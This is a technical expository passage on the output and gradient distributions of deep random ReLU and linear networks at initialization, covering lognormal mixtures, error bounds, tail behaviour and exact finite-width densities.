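Hanin and Nica prove the moment estimate by counting paths. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum over all paths through the network. A path passes through one unit in every layer and contributes the product of the weights along it. Expanding the $k$th power of the squared length gives a sum of terms, each the product of the contributions of $2k$ paths.

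Averaging over the weights removes every product in which some weight appears an odd number of times, since the weights are symmetric. In the surviving products, the routes travel in pairs. One can then think of $k$ double routes that each pick a unit at random in every layer:

1. Usually the $k$ double routes pass through $k$ different units, and the layer contributes a factor of 1.
2. With probability about $k(k-1)/(2n)$, two of them meet at the same unit. The layer then contributes $3/p$. The 3 arises because four strands can split into pairs in three ways, and the $1/p$ arises because only one unit has to be on instead of two.
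3. More complicated meetings have probability of order $1/n^2$ and go into the error term.

On average, then, a layer multiplies the $k$th moment by

$$1+\Big(\frac3p-1\Big)\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

Multiplying over the layers gives the exponential in the theorem. For $k=2$ and $p=\tfrac12$, the factor is $1+5/n$, the one in the kurtosis formula.

These moments don't determine the distribution, because other distributions have exactly the same moments as a lognormal. Hanin and Nica therefore give an independent proof for the distribution.

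That proof tracks the logarithm of the squared length from layer to layer. With Gaussian weights, the increments are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem is enough. With other weights, the increments are dependent because the size of each one depends slightly on how evenly the previous layer's activations are spread. The proof then subtracts from each increment its expected value given the earlier layers. The running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, which means that its next step has mean zero whatever has happened so far.

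A central limit theorem for martingales applies if the variances of the steps, each calculated given the earlier layers, add up to nearly the same total in every draw and no single step dominates. Hanin and Nica verify both conditions. The total variance is $\beta$ and the subtracted means add up to $-\beta/2$, each up to an error of order $\sum 1/n_i^2$.

If every unit in a ReLU layer outputs zero, the logarithm of that layer's factor is negative infinity. To avoid this, the logarithm of each factor is cut off at a fixed lower level, which has been shown to almost never matter in wide layers.

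The exponent $1/5$ in the error estimate comes from the general martingale theorem. For Gaussian weights, the classical Berry–Esseen estimate for sums of independent variables gives a smaller error bound, of order $1/\sqrt L$ in the joint limit.

### Why one output is a mixture

Hanin and Nica's theorem describes the length of a whole layer. With Gaussian weights, a single output is that random length times an independent Gaussian, so in the joint limit

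$$z=\sigma\,Z_1\,\exp\Big(-\frac\beta4+\frac{\sqrt\beta}{2}\,Z_2\Big),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\sigma$ is the output's standard deviation. The exponent is half of a $\mathcal N(-\beta/2,\beta)$ variable because the output scales with the length, not the squared length.

A signed output can't be lognormal, and even its absolute value isn't close to lognormal unless $\beta$ is large. The logarithm of $|z|$ is the sum of a Gaussian part with variance $\beta/4$ and the term $\log|Z_1|$, which isn't Gaussian and has variance $\pi^2/8\approx1.23$. The Gaussian part accounts for only a third of the total variance at $\beta=2.5$ and for half at $\beta\approx4.9$.

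### How fast depth can grow

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, studied the output directly. They were interested in Bayesian neural networks, where the distribution of the output before any training data is called the prior predictive distribution. Their Theorem 5.1 lets the depth grow as a power of the width,

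$$L=c+\gamma n^{s},$$

with Gaussian weights, one input of length 1 and one output. (They write $\beta$ for the exponent $s$, and their $L$ includes the output layer, which makes no difference in the limit.) As $n$ grows, the even moments behave as follows:

$$\mathbb E[z^{2k}]\;\to\;\begin{cases}(2k-1)!! & \text{if } s<1,\\[2pt] (2k-1)!!\;e^{\frac52\gamma k(k-1)} & \text{if } s=1,\\[2pt] \infty & \text{if } s>1 \text{ and } k\ge2.\end{cases}$$

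Here $(2k-1)!! = 1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2k-1)$ is the $2k$th moment of a standard Gaussian. The exponential in the middle case is the corresponding moment of the lognormal factor.

The threshold lies at linear growth because $\beta=5L/n$ behaves like $5\gamma n^{s-1}$, which tends to 0, $5\gamma$ or infinity when $s$ is less than, equal to or greater than 1. If the depth is the square root of the width, for instance, a network of width 100 has 10 hidden layers and $\beta=0.5$, while a network of width 10,000 has 100 hidden layers and $\beta=0.05$. The wider network is closer to Gaussian even though it is ten times deeper. If the depth is instead a tenth of the width, $\beta$ is 0.5 at every size, so increasing both together never makes the network Gaussian.

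When $s>1$, a typical output tends to 0, as in the fixed-width limit, despite the diverging moments. The variance stays at 1 because of outputs that become ever rarer and larger.

For $s<1$, Noci and colleagues could conclude that the distribution itself converges to a Gaussian, since a Gaussian is determined by its moments. For $s=1$ they proved only that the moments converge, and they knew of no result on whether the mixture is determined by its moments. It isn't, because replacing the lognormal factor with a different positive variable that has the same even moments gives a different mixture with all the same moments.

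Hanin and Nica's theorem can fill this gap. It shows that the length converges in distribution. The output is the length times an independent Gaussian, so the output converges in distribution to the mixture. Hanin later proved this limit for the output directly, in the paper that introduced the effective depth $L/n$. *Wide neural networks with general weights* records the result, which holds whenever $L/n$ tends to a finite constant. If that constant is 0, the mixture reduces to a Gaussian.

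Noci and colleagues also tested the mixture at finite size. They fixed the width at 100, increased the depth from 1 to 50, and drew 10,000 random networks to estimate the output distribution. As the depth grew, the distribution moved away from the Gaussian but continued to follow the mixture in both its density and cumulative distribution function.

With 10,000 draws, sampling error in the cumulative distribution function can reach about 0.014. The mixture and the Gaussian differ by about 0.13 at depth 50, so the test separates them easily. It can't separate them in the shallowest networks, where the gap is smaller than the sampling error. The test also doesn't check events rarer than about one in 10,000, or values of $\beta$ above 2.5.

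### The order of the limits

The two limits that send width and depth to infinity one after the other give incompatible answers. Let $Z$ be the squared length of the last layer's signal divided by its mean. Then

$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\log Z=0, \qquad\qquad \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\lim_{L\to\infty}\log Z=-\infty .$$

In the second case, the signal has already vanished at each fixed width, so widening the network afterwards can't bring it back.

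The network's output converges to a Gaussian of constant variance if the width $n$ goes to infinity before the depth $L$, and to 0 if the depth goes first. If both grow together, $L/n$ can tend to any positive constant, and each constant gives a limit between these two extremes. So "large width and large depth" doesn't specify a distribution unless the ratio is also given.

For very deep and narrow networks, *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) studies the limit in which the depth $L$ grows while the width stays fixed. It covers networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them by zero. It proves that the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by $L$, converges to a constant $\lambda$, and that the difference between this logarithm and $L\lambda$, divided by $\sqrt L$, converges to a Gaussian. The weight matrices of different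 layers must be independent and have the same distribution, but the individual weights needn't be Gaussian.

As in the linear network of width 2, the drift and the variance are then two separate constants. At widths of about 10 or less, calculating both from a single layer's factor is better than using $5/n$.

### Error bounds for the Gaussian approximation

Other work bounds the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit. Many of these results use a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how closely one can match draws from two distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference between matched draws, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root mean square difference.

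For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and one input, a bound follows almost immediately from the mixture. Scale the output to variance 1 and write it as $\sqrt V\,g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian and $V$ is the normalized squared length. Matching this output with $g$ itself gives a root mean square difference of

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\sqrt V-1)^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt\beta}{2}$$

for small $\beta$. This is about 0.11 for the network of width 5,000 in the example. For the one of width 100, the exact expression for the lognormal gives 0.73, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the output.

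*Wide neural networks with general weights* obtains the same order, $\sqrt{L/n}$, for He-initialized ReLU networks, in both the 1-Wasserstein distance and the largest gap between cumulative distribution functions. (The paper's introduction gives $L/n$, but its detailed statement has the square root.) The true gap between the distribution functions is smaller, since $0.07\beta$ is about $0.34\,L/n$. This agrees with the upper and lower bounds of order $1/n$ that Favaro and colleagues (2025) proved for networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights. Their constants aren't explicit, so their theorem doesn't show how the error grows with depth.

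Basteri and Trevisan (2024) gave the first such bound for deep networks. It covers any activation function with a bounded slope and any finite set of inputs, and it decreases like $1/\sqrt n$. The error from layer $\ell$, however, carries the factor

$$\big(\text{steepest slope of }\varphi\big)^{L-\ell}\;C_W^{(L-\ell)/2}.$$

For ReLU with He initialization, this factor is $2^{(L-\ell)/2}$. With 50 hidden layers, the bound multiplies the first layer's error by about 24 million, so the bound is useless at width 5,000. The growth comes from the method of proof, which assumes that ReLU has slope 1 everywhere. ReLU actually has slope 0 for half of its inputs, which on average offsets the factor of 2 in the weight variance.

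With a single hidden layer there is no such growth. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* restates the bound for that case with an explicit constant. For one input and He initialization, the constant is $\sqrt5$, so the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most $\sqrt{5/n} = \sqrt\beta$.

Several papers from 2026 allow more general weights or architectures. Their guarantees hold at fixed depth, and they become very weak or unspecified as the depth grows. *Wide neural networks with general weights* has the most explicit result. It covers non-Gaussian weights and any activation function with a bounded slope, provided the biases are Gaussian with positive variance. The bound decreases like $1/\sqrt n$, but two of the factors in its constant are $7\cdot2^{4L+16}$ and $L^{3L+11}$, which already multiply to more than $10^{13}$ for two hidden layers.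 As a result, the paper can prove convergence to a Gaussian with growing depth only while

$$L\le\Big(\big(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\big)\log_2 n\Big)^{1/3}$$

for some $\varepsilon>0$. A depth of 3 satisfies this condition only at widths above $2^{54}$, or about $10^{16}$. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, by contrast, it is enough that $L/n$ tends to 0.

*Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) proves a bound that shrinks more slowly with width as depth increases. For $L$ hidden layers of width comparable to $n$ and weights with finite moments of every order, the 1-Wasserstein bound is of order $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. The exponent is close to $1/6$ for one hidden layer and $1/36$ for two, so halving the bound for two hidden layers requires a width about 70 billion times larger. The exponent shrinks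 at every layer because the induction first works with a weaker distance and then converts back. But the theorem makes no assumption about the limiting covariance matrix, which many of the faster rates require to be invertible.

Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the weights by Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and added up the errors. With Gaussian biases, they obtained a 1-Wasserstein bound of $C\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}$. They don't specify how the constant $C$ depends on the depth. The activation function must be bounded and have three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Without biases, the smoothness requirement doubles with every layer, and a network with five hidden layers needs 48 bounded derivatives.

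*Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) extended the $1/\sqrt n$ rate to many other architectures. A tensor program is a list of matrix multiplications and entry-by-entry functions that describes a network's computation. The format can express networks that reuse weights, such as recurrent networks, and an extension covers attention layers like those in transformers. The constant multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ depends on the whole program. Adding a layer produces a new program with a new constant, so the theorem gives no rate for depth and width growing together.

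## How heavy the tails are

Under a Gaussian, a value more than ten standard deviations from zero essentially never occurs. In a deep random network such values do occur, and how often depends on the *tail* of the output distribution, the probability $P(|z|>x)$ for large $x$. The table lists four rates at which the tail can decay, where $k=L+1$ is the number of weight matrices and $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants.

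| Tail | $P(\lvert z\rvert>x)$ falls roughly like | Finite moments | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-x^2/2}$ | all | infinite-width limit |
| Stretched exponential | $e^{-c\,x^{2/k}}$ | all | ReLU or linear network of finite width and depth |
| Lognormal | $e^{-2(\log x)^2/\beta}$ | all | joint limit |
| Power law | $x^{-\alpha}$ | only those of order below $\alpha$ | random biases, fixed width, infinite depth |

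The *moment generating function* $\mathbb E[e^{tz}]$ is finite for every $t$ in the first row and infinite for every $t\neq0$ in the last two rows. In the second row, it is finite for all $t$ when $k=1$, finite only for small $t$ when $k=2$, and infinite when $k\ge3$.

Every finite ReLU network with Gaussian weights belongs in the second row, which describes the tail as $x$ goes to infinity. But in a wide network, the tail may only follow the stretched exponential at values too rare to ever be observed.

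### Products of finitely many Gaussians

Take a linear network of width 1 whose weights have variance 1. It multiplies its input by $k$ independent standard Gaussians. The most likely way for the product to reach a large value $x$ is for every factor to have size about $x^{1/k}$. Each factor does so with probability roughly $e^{-x^{2/k}/2}$, so

$$P(|z|>x)\approx \exp\Big(-\frac k2\,x^{2/k}\Big).$$

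One weight gives the Gaussian rate $e^{-x^2/2}$, two give $e^{-x}$, and four give $e^{-2\sqrt x}$.

The same argument works for a ReLU network of width $n$ with He initialization, using the layer factors. The exponent $2/k$ stays the same, and the constant becomes

$$c=\frac k2\Big(\frac n2\Big)^{L/k}.$$

So width makes the tail lighter through the constant and has no effect on the exponent.

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved an upper bound of this form. They call a variable *sub-Weibull* with tail parameter $\theta$ if, up to rescaling,

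$$P(|X|\ge x)\le a\,\exp\big(-x^{1/\theta}\big).$$

A Gaussian has $\theta=\tfrac12$, an exponential variable has $\theta=1$, and larger values allow heavier tails. Their theorem states that every unit in layer $\ell$ is sub-Weibull with $\theta=\ell/2$, and that no smaller $\theta$ works. It requires independent Gaussian weights and an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. (If the activation function is bounded, the activations are bounded too, and their tails are trivially no heavier than Gaussian.)

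The proof follows the size of high moments, $\|X\|_r=(\mathbb E|X|^r)^{1/r}$, as $r$ grows:

1. A first-layer pre-activation is Gaussian, so $\|X\|_r$ grows like $\sqrt r$.
2. ReLU changes this by at most a constant factor.
3. Multiplying by a fresh Gaussian weight contributes another factor of $\sqrt r$, so layer $\ell$ has growth $r^{\ell/2}$.
4. The next pre-activation sums many such products, which are dependent. Powers of the activations in one layer have non-negative covariance, so the dependence can't cancel the growth.

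Proving that a tail is heavy requires a lower bound on it. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) supplies one that matches the upper bound. For ReLU networks, the paper bounds the tail of a layer-$\ell$ pre-activation above and below by functions of the form $e^{-x^{2/\ell}\,l(x)}$, where $l$ varies more slowly than any power of $x$.

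They also allowed other weight distributions. If the weights in layer $i$ have tails like $e^{-x^{\beta_i}}$ (these $\beta_i$ are unrelated to the accumulated log-variance), the exponent $b$ for the pre-activations satisfies

$$\frac1b=\frac1{\beta_1}+\cdots+\frac1{\beta_\ell}.$$

Weights with exponential tails in every layer therefore give $b=1/\ell$, half the exponent that Gaussian weights give.

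Their numerical check used a small network with four hidden layers of four units each and a million random draws. A suitable plot of the empirical tail should be a straight line for each layer, with slopes of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 from the first layer to the fourth. The curves looked roughly consistent with these slopes, but the authors fixed the slopes of the comparison lines in advance and chose the lines' heights by hand.

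Such a check would be hopeless at realistic widths. For a ReLU network of width 100 with 50 hidden layers, the stretched exponential describes outputs so large that every layer must multiply the squared length by much more than 1. Even a doubling at each layer corresponds to an output of about $2\times10^8$ standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding that is around $10^{-150}$. The lognormal rate is the relevant one at any probability large enough to measure.

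### Exact densities at finite width

The output density for a single input has an exact formula when the weights are Gaussian and the biases are zero. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) derived it in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, and Noci and colleagues derived it at about the same time.

The formula uses the *Meijer G-function*, a very general function that includes many familiar ones as special cases. Only one type is needed here. Given numbers $b_1,\dots,b_k$, it is the function $G(y\,|\,b_1,\dots,b_k)$ on the positive numbers that satisfies

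$$\int_0^\infty y^{s-1}\,G(y\,|\,b_1,\dots,b_k)\,dy=\Gamma(b_1+s)\cdots\Gamma(b_k+s),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With $k=1$ and $b_1=0$, the right side is $\Gamma(s)$, and $G(y)=e^{-y}$. Putting $y=z^2/2$ gives the Gaussian density, up to a constant. With $k=2$, $G$ is a Bessel function of the type usually written $K_\nu$.

Products of gamma functions appear because the network multiplies independent random lengths. Half of a chi-squared variable is a *gamma variable*, whose moments are ratios of gamma functions, and each moment of a product of independent variables is the product of their moments. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) treats such G-functions as densities of products of gamma variables, up to scaling.

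For a linear network with one output of variance 1, the density is

$$p(z)=C\;G\Big(\frac{n^L z^2}{2^{L+1}}\,\Big|\,0,\tfrac{n-1}2,\dots,\tfrac{n-1}2\Big),$$

with $L$ copies of $\tfrac{n-1}{2}$ and a known constant $C$. Noci and colleagues proved it one layer at a time. Given the previous layer, the next one is Gaussian, and averaging that Gaussian over a G-function density yields another G-function with one more parameter. In their supplemental material, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also derived it by direct integration.

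One hidden layer of width 2 gives a particularly simple case. The Bessel function reduces to an exponential, and the output has the *Laplace* density

$$p(z)=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,e^{-\sqrt2\,|z|}.$$

For even $n$, the output is a sum of $n/2$ independent Laplace variables, which also explains why it becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows.

In a ReLU network, each layer has a random number of active units. Once those numbers are fixed, the output has the same distribution as that of a linear network with the corresponding smaller widths. The ReLU density is therefore an average of linear densities with binomial weights, plus a point mass at zero from networks in which every unit in some layer is inactive. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found that both the linear and ReLU formulas matched simulations of $10^8$ random networks at one, two and three hidden layers.

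They also plotted a linear network with hidden widths 100, 2 and 100, whose distribution was visibly non-Gaussian despite the two wide layers. Its kurtosis is 6.2, compared with 3.2 for three layers of width 100 and 24 for three layers of width 2.

The exact ReLU formula is practical only for small networks. It has one term for each combination of active-unit counts, so 50 layers of width 100 would need $100^{50}=10^{100}$ terms.

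Expanding the density in powers of $1/n$ is a cheaper alternative. To first order, the output of a network with small $\beta$ has density

$$p(z)\approx\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[1+\frac\beta8\big(z^4-6z^2+3\big)\Big].$$

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan print a ReLU correction twice this size, but the fourth moments in their supplement give the coefficient $\beta/8$. They point out that this expansion is a Gaussian times a polynomial at every order, so its tail is essentially Gaussian and can't reproduce the true tail.

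The corrected density becomes less accurate farther into the tails. For the ReLU network of width 5,000 with 50 hidden layers, where $\beta=0.05$, it puts one output in 6,700 beyond four standard deviations. The normal-lognormal mixture gives one in 5,700 and the plain Gaussian one in 15,800, so the correction recovers most of the difference. Beyond eight standard deviations, the probability from the corrected density is too low by a factor of about 2,000. For $\beta$ above $4/3$, the corrected density is negative near $z=\pm\sqrt3$.

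### Kurtosis, and what it leaves out

The kurtosis formula for ReLU networks follows from the layer factors. Scale the output to variance 1 and write it as $z=\sqrt V\,g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian and $V$ is the product of the $L$ independent factors. Each factor has mean 1 and variance $5/n$, so its mean square is $1+5/n$. Since $\mathbb E[g^4]=3$,

$$\text{kurtosis}=3\,\mathbb E[V^2]=3\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L.$$

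At $n=100$ and $L=50$, this is about 34.4, while a linear network of the same shape has only $3\times1.02^{50}\approx8.1$.

In the lognormal approximation, half of $\mathbb E[V^2]$ comes from the roughly 1 in 1,300 networks with the largest $V$, so a small sample of networks will usually underestimate the kurtosis.

Kurtosis is also a single number, and it doesn't identify the type of tail. The linear network with one hidden layer of width 2 has kurtosis exactly 6. So does the normal-lognormal mixture with $\beta=\log 2\approx0.69$, the limit for ReLU networks about 0.14 times as deep as they are wide. Here is how often their outputs exceed a given number of standard deviations:

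| Beyond | Gaussian | Width 2, one hidden layer | Mixture, $\beta=0.69$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 300 |
| 10 | $1.5\times10^{-23}$ | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| 20 | $5.5\times10^{-89}$ | 1 in 1.9 trillion | 1 in 170 million |

At four standard deviations the two networks are nearly indistinguishable, but at twenty the mixture produces exceedances about 11,000 times as often.

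### Deep Gaussian processes

A random variance fattens the tails of other layered models too. A *deep Gaussian process* is a chain of random functions, each drawn from a Gaussian process and applied to the output of the one before. A random neural network with Gaussian weights is a special case, but in general each layer can represent far more functions than a finite set of units can, even at width 1. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) used these models in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* to separate the effect of width from the effect of how many functions a network can represent.

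Their argument rests on Jensen's inequality. Let $V$ be the output variance given the earlier layers. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{tz}\big]=\mathbb E\big[e^{t^2V/2}\big]\ \ge\ e^{t^2\,\mathbb E[V]/2},$$

and the right side belongs to a Gaussian with the same overall variance. The inequality is strict whenever $V$ is random and $t\neq0$. (For a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers the left side is infinite, so there the useful version of the result is that every even moment from the fourth on is at least the Gaussian one.) Pleiss and Cunningham also proved that the density at zero is at least the Gaussian density, so the distribution has a sharper peak as well as fatter tails.

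Wider layers narrow the gap by averaging many independent contributions to $V$. As width goes to infinity, the model becomes an ordinary Gaussian process at any fixed depth.

The tails get fatter with depth. In a three-layer model, we can average $V$ over the second layer with the first layer fixed, and then average over the first layer. Each average removes some randomness from $V$ and lowers $\mathbb E[e^{t^2V/2}]$. In this sense, a three-layer model has fatter tails than the two-layer model with the matching covariance, which has fatter tails than the Gaussian.

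These fatter tails need not decay more slowly than a Gaussian's. Suppose the last layer uses the common covariance function $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two points. A single output then has variance exactly 1 whatever the earlier layers do, so it is exactly Gaussian. The difference between the outputs at two inputs has a random variance, $2(1-e^{-d^2/2})$. If $d$ is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, this difference has a kurtosis of 5.7 at width 1. Averaging over independent copies, as Pleiss and Cunningham do, reduces the kurtosis to 3.27 at width 10 and 3.03 at width 100. But the variance cannot exceed 2, so the tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with variance 2.

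Pleiss and Cunningham also tested whether extra depth helps on real data. They matched the means and covariances of one-, two- and three-layer models and compared their predictions on six regression datasets. The three-layer model beat the ordinary Gaussian process on five of them. Since the covariances matched, the improvement had to come from the model being non-Gaussian.

### Where the lognormal fails at fixed width

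In the joint limit, the lognormal gives both the distribution and the moments of the squared length. At fixed width it gives only the bulk of the distribution, and its moments can be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

The mean of the width-2 linear network at 20 layers was already an example of this. At depth $L$, the lognormal fitted to the log-mean and log-variance has a mean of about $e^{0.245L}$, while the true mean is always 1. The error is larger for the second moment, which grows by a factor of about 8.5 per layer in the fitted lognormal instead of the true factor of 2.

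The true mean comes mostly from networks whose logarithm is near $+0.423L$, while a typical network's is near $-0.577L$. The gap is about $L$, but the central limit theorem is reliable only within a few multiples of $\sqrt L$ of the typical value.

Wide layers make the error much smaller. For a ReLU network, expanding the logarithm of the layer factor one order further shows that the fitted lognormal overestimates the mean by a factor of about $e^{5.2L/n^2}$, which is an error of only 2.6% at width 100 and depth 50. In the joint limit, $L/n^2$ tends to 0 and the error disappears. The lognormal's low moments are therefore accurate when the depth is small compared with the *square* of the width.

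Moments have a second limitation: even a complete list of them doesn't determine a lognormal, as Hu and Huang note, citing a 1963 paper by Heyde. To see this, take a lognormal density $f(y)$ with log-mean $\mu$ and log-variance $\beta$, and replace it by

$$f(y)\Big[1+\sin\Big(\frac{2\pi(\log y-\mu)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

Multiplying by $y^r$ shifts the Gaussian for $\log y$ by $r\beta$, which is a whole number of periods of the sine when $r$ is a whole number. The sine term therefore still averages to zero, and every whole-number moment is unchanged. But the new distribution differs from the lognormal. At $\beta=2.5$, only 39% of it lies below the lognormal's median. So even if every measured moment matches its predicted value, the distribution may not be lognormal.

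### Random biases and a true power law

With zero biases, the signal in a very deep network of fixed width shrinks towards zero. Random biases prevent this, because they add new signal at every layer.

Keep He initialization for the weights, but draw the biases from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Let $q$ be the variance of a layer's pre-activations given the previous layer. The weights multiply this variance by a layer factor $R$ and the biases add $\sigma_b^2$, so at the next layer

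$$q'=Rq+\sigma_b^2.$$

Since $\mathbb E[R]=1$, the mean of $q$ grows by $\sigma_b^2$ at every layer, and the infinite-width formula predicts this growth for every network. But at fixed width, $\log R$ has a negative mean, so multiplying by $R$ tends to shrink $q$ in a typical network, while the biases keep it from falling below $\sigma_b^2$. The distribution of $q$ converges to a *stationary law*, which does not change when another layer is added.

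Kesten (1973), in *Random Difference Equations and Renewal Theory for Products of Random Matrices*, studied recursions of this kind, and Goldie (1991), in *Implicit Renewal Theory and Tails of Solutions of Random Equations*, treated a wider class of random equations. Slides titled *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* give a compact statement for $X=AX+B$, where the two sides have the same distribution and $X$ on the right is independent of $(A,B)$. Suppose that $\mathbb E[\log A]<0$ and that some $\kappa>0$ satisfies

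$$\mathbb E[A^\kappa]=1.$$

If $\mathbb E[A^\kappa\log^+A]$ and $\mathbb E[|B|^\kappa]$ are also finite, the tail of $X$ is proportional to $x^{-\kappa}$. (This form also requires that the values of $\log A$ don't all lie on an evenly spaced grid. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) treats the excluded case, where the tail need not follow a pure power law.)

A short calculation explains the condition on $\kappa$. For very large $x$, adding $B$ hardly matters. If $P(X>x)=Cx^{-\kappa}$, then

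$$P(AX>x)=C\,x^{-\kappa}\,\mathbb E[A^\kappa],$$

which agrees with the original tail only if $\mathbb E[A^\kappa]=1$.

The ReLU recursion meets these conditions with $A=R$ and $B=\sigma_b^2$. Because $\mathbb E[R]=1$, the exponent is $\kappa=1$, and $P(q>x)$ is proportional to $1/x$. The stationary law therefore has an infinite mean, which is consistent with the finite-depth mean growing as layers are added.

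For wide layers, one can go further and find the whole distribution. Each layer then changes $q$ only slightly, and treating depth as continuous time gives

$$P(q\le x)\approx e^{-\theta/x},\qquad \theta=\tfrac25\,n\,\sigma_b^2.$$

The output $z$ is approximately $\sqrt\theta$ times a Student $t$ variable with two degrees of freedom, so $P(|z|>x)\approx\theta/x^2$ for large $x$ and its variance is infinite.

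For example, with width 100 and $\sigma_b^2=0.01$, $\theta=0.4$. The median of $q$ is 0.58, but one network in 100 has $q$ above 40. About one output in 250 exceeds 10 in absolute value, and one in 25,000 exceeds 100.

At finite depth, the distribution of $q$ follows this power law only over a limited range, and all its moments are finite. In the rare networks that reach a large $q$, $\log q$ grows by an average of about $5/(2n)$ per layer. After $L$ layers, the $1/x$ tail therefore extends only to about $\theta e^{\beta/2}$, with $\beta=5L/n$ as before. At width 100, this limit is $3.5\,\theta$ after 50 layers, which is too short a range to resemble a power law, and about $22{,}000\,\theta$ after 400 layers.

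The exponent is very sensitive to the weight variance. With variance $C_W/n$ instead of $2/n$, the layer factor becomes $(C_W/2)R$, and for $C_W$ close to 2 the condition gives

$$\kappa\approx1+\frac{2n}5\log\frac2{C_W}.$$

At width 100, lowering $C_W$ from 2 to 1.9 raises $\kappa$ from 1 to about 3, which makes the mean and variance of $q$ finite. At width 1,000, the same change raises $\kappa$ to about 21. Raising $C_W$ to 2.02 at width 100 lowers $\kappa$ to about 0.6, and above about 2.05 the typical signal grows without limit, so there is no stationary law.

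These power laws come from ordinary Gaussian weights and biases. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) instead builds a power law into the weights by giving each unit's outgoing weights a shared random variance. If that variance is heavy-tailed enough, the output keeps a power-law tail even in the infinite-width limit.

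## Derivatives and gradients

The same random factors that change the length of a signal also change how strongly a network responds to a small change in its input. The *input-output Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. If we treat the last hidden layer's activations as the outputs, the chain rule gives

$$J = D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

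where $D^{(\ell)}$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes $\varphi'(z_i^{(\ell)})$. When the input moves a short distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$, the last activations move by about $\varepsilon Ju$, so $\|Ju\|^2$ measures the network's sensitivity in that direction.

In a linear network every $D^{(\ell)}$ is the identity, so $J$ is a product of independent random matrices. In a ReLU network the diagonal entries of $D^{(\ell)}$ are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. Which units are on in layer 3 depends on the weights of layers 1 to 3, so the matrices in the product are not obviously independent.

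With zero biases, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=Dz$ implies $a^{(L)}=Jx$, so the product identity for the signal already gives the distribution of $\|Ju\|^2$ when $u$ points along $x$. Other directions need a further argument, because which units are on depends on $x$, not on $u$.

### Replacing the on-off pattern by coin flips

A unit with incoming weights $w$ is on if $w\cdot a>0$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering its layer. If it is on, it contributes $(w\cdot v)^2$ to the squared length of the next derivative vector, where $v$ is the derivative of $a$ in the direction $u$. As in Hanin and Nica's theorem for the signal, reversing the sign of $w$ switches the unit between on and off without changing the network's distribution. This also leaves $(w\cdot v)^2$ unchanged, so whether the unit is on is independent of $(w\cdot v)^2$.

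With Gaussian weights, $w\cdot v$ is a Gaussian of variance $2\|v\|^2/n$ given the earlier layers. The layer therefore multiplies $\|v\|^2$ by $\frac2n\sum_i\xi_i g_i^2$, where the $\xi_i$ are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1 and the $g_i$ are standard Gaussians. This has the same distribution as the layer factor of the signal. For an input with $n$ entries and any unit vector $u$,

$$\|Ju\|^2 \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; F_1F_2\cdots F_L .$$

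The derivative in a fixed direction is thus approximately lognormal with the same $\beta\approx5L/n$ as the signal.

Proposition 2 of Hanin and Nica is more general, since it covers all the weight distributions that their theorem allows and describes the whole matrix. Multiplying each row of $J$ by a random sign gives the same distribution as if every $D^{(\ell)}$ contained coin flips independent of all the weights. These signs don't affect lengths, so the equivalence holds jointly for any collection of directions.

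Their proof attaches two random signs to each unit, one multiplying its incoming weights and bias and the other its outgoing weights. By symmetry, the altered network has the same distribution as the original. The proof then fixes the original weights and goes through the layers in order. A unit's incoming sign determines whether it is on, and its outgoing sign then determines the product of the two signs. Each combination of on-off states and sign products comes from exactly one choice of signs, so all combinations are equally likely whatever the weights are.

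The argument also holds with random biases, provided their distribution is symmetric too. Biases can give the signal a power-law distribution at fixed width, but they don't change the distribution of the derivative. In a very deep network of fixed width with random biases and He initialization, the signal therefore stays away from zero while its derivative shrinks towards zero, so the output barely depends on the input.

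### Composed Gaussian processes

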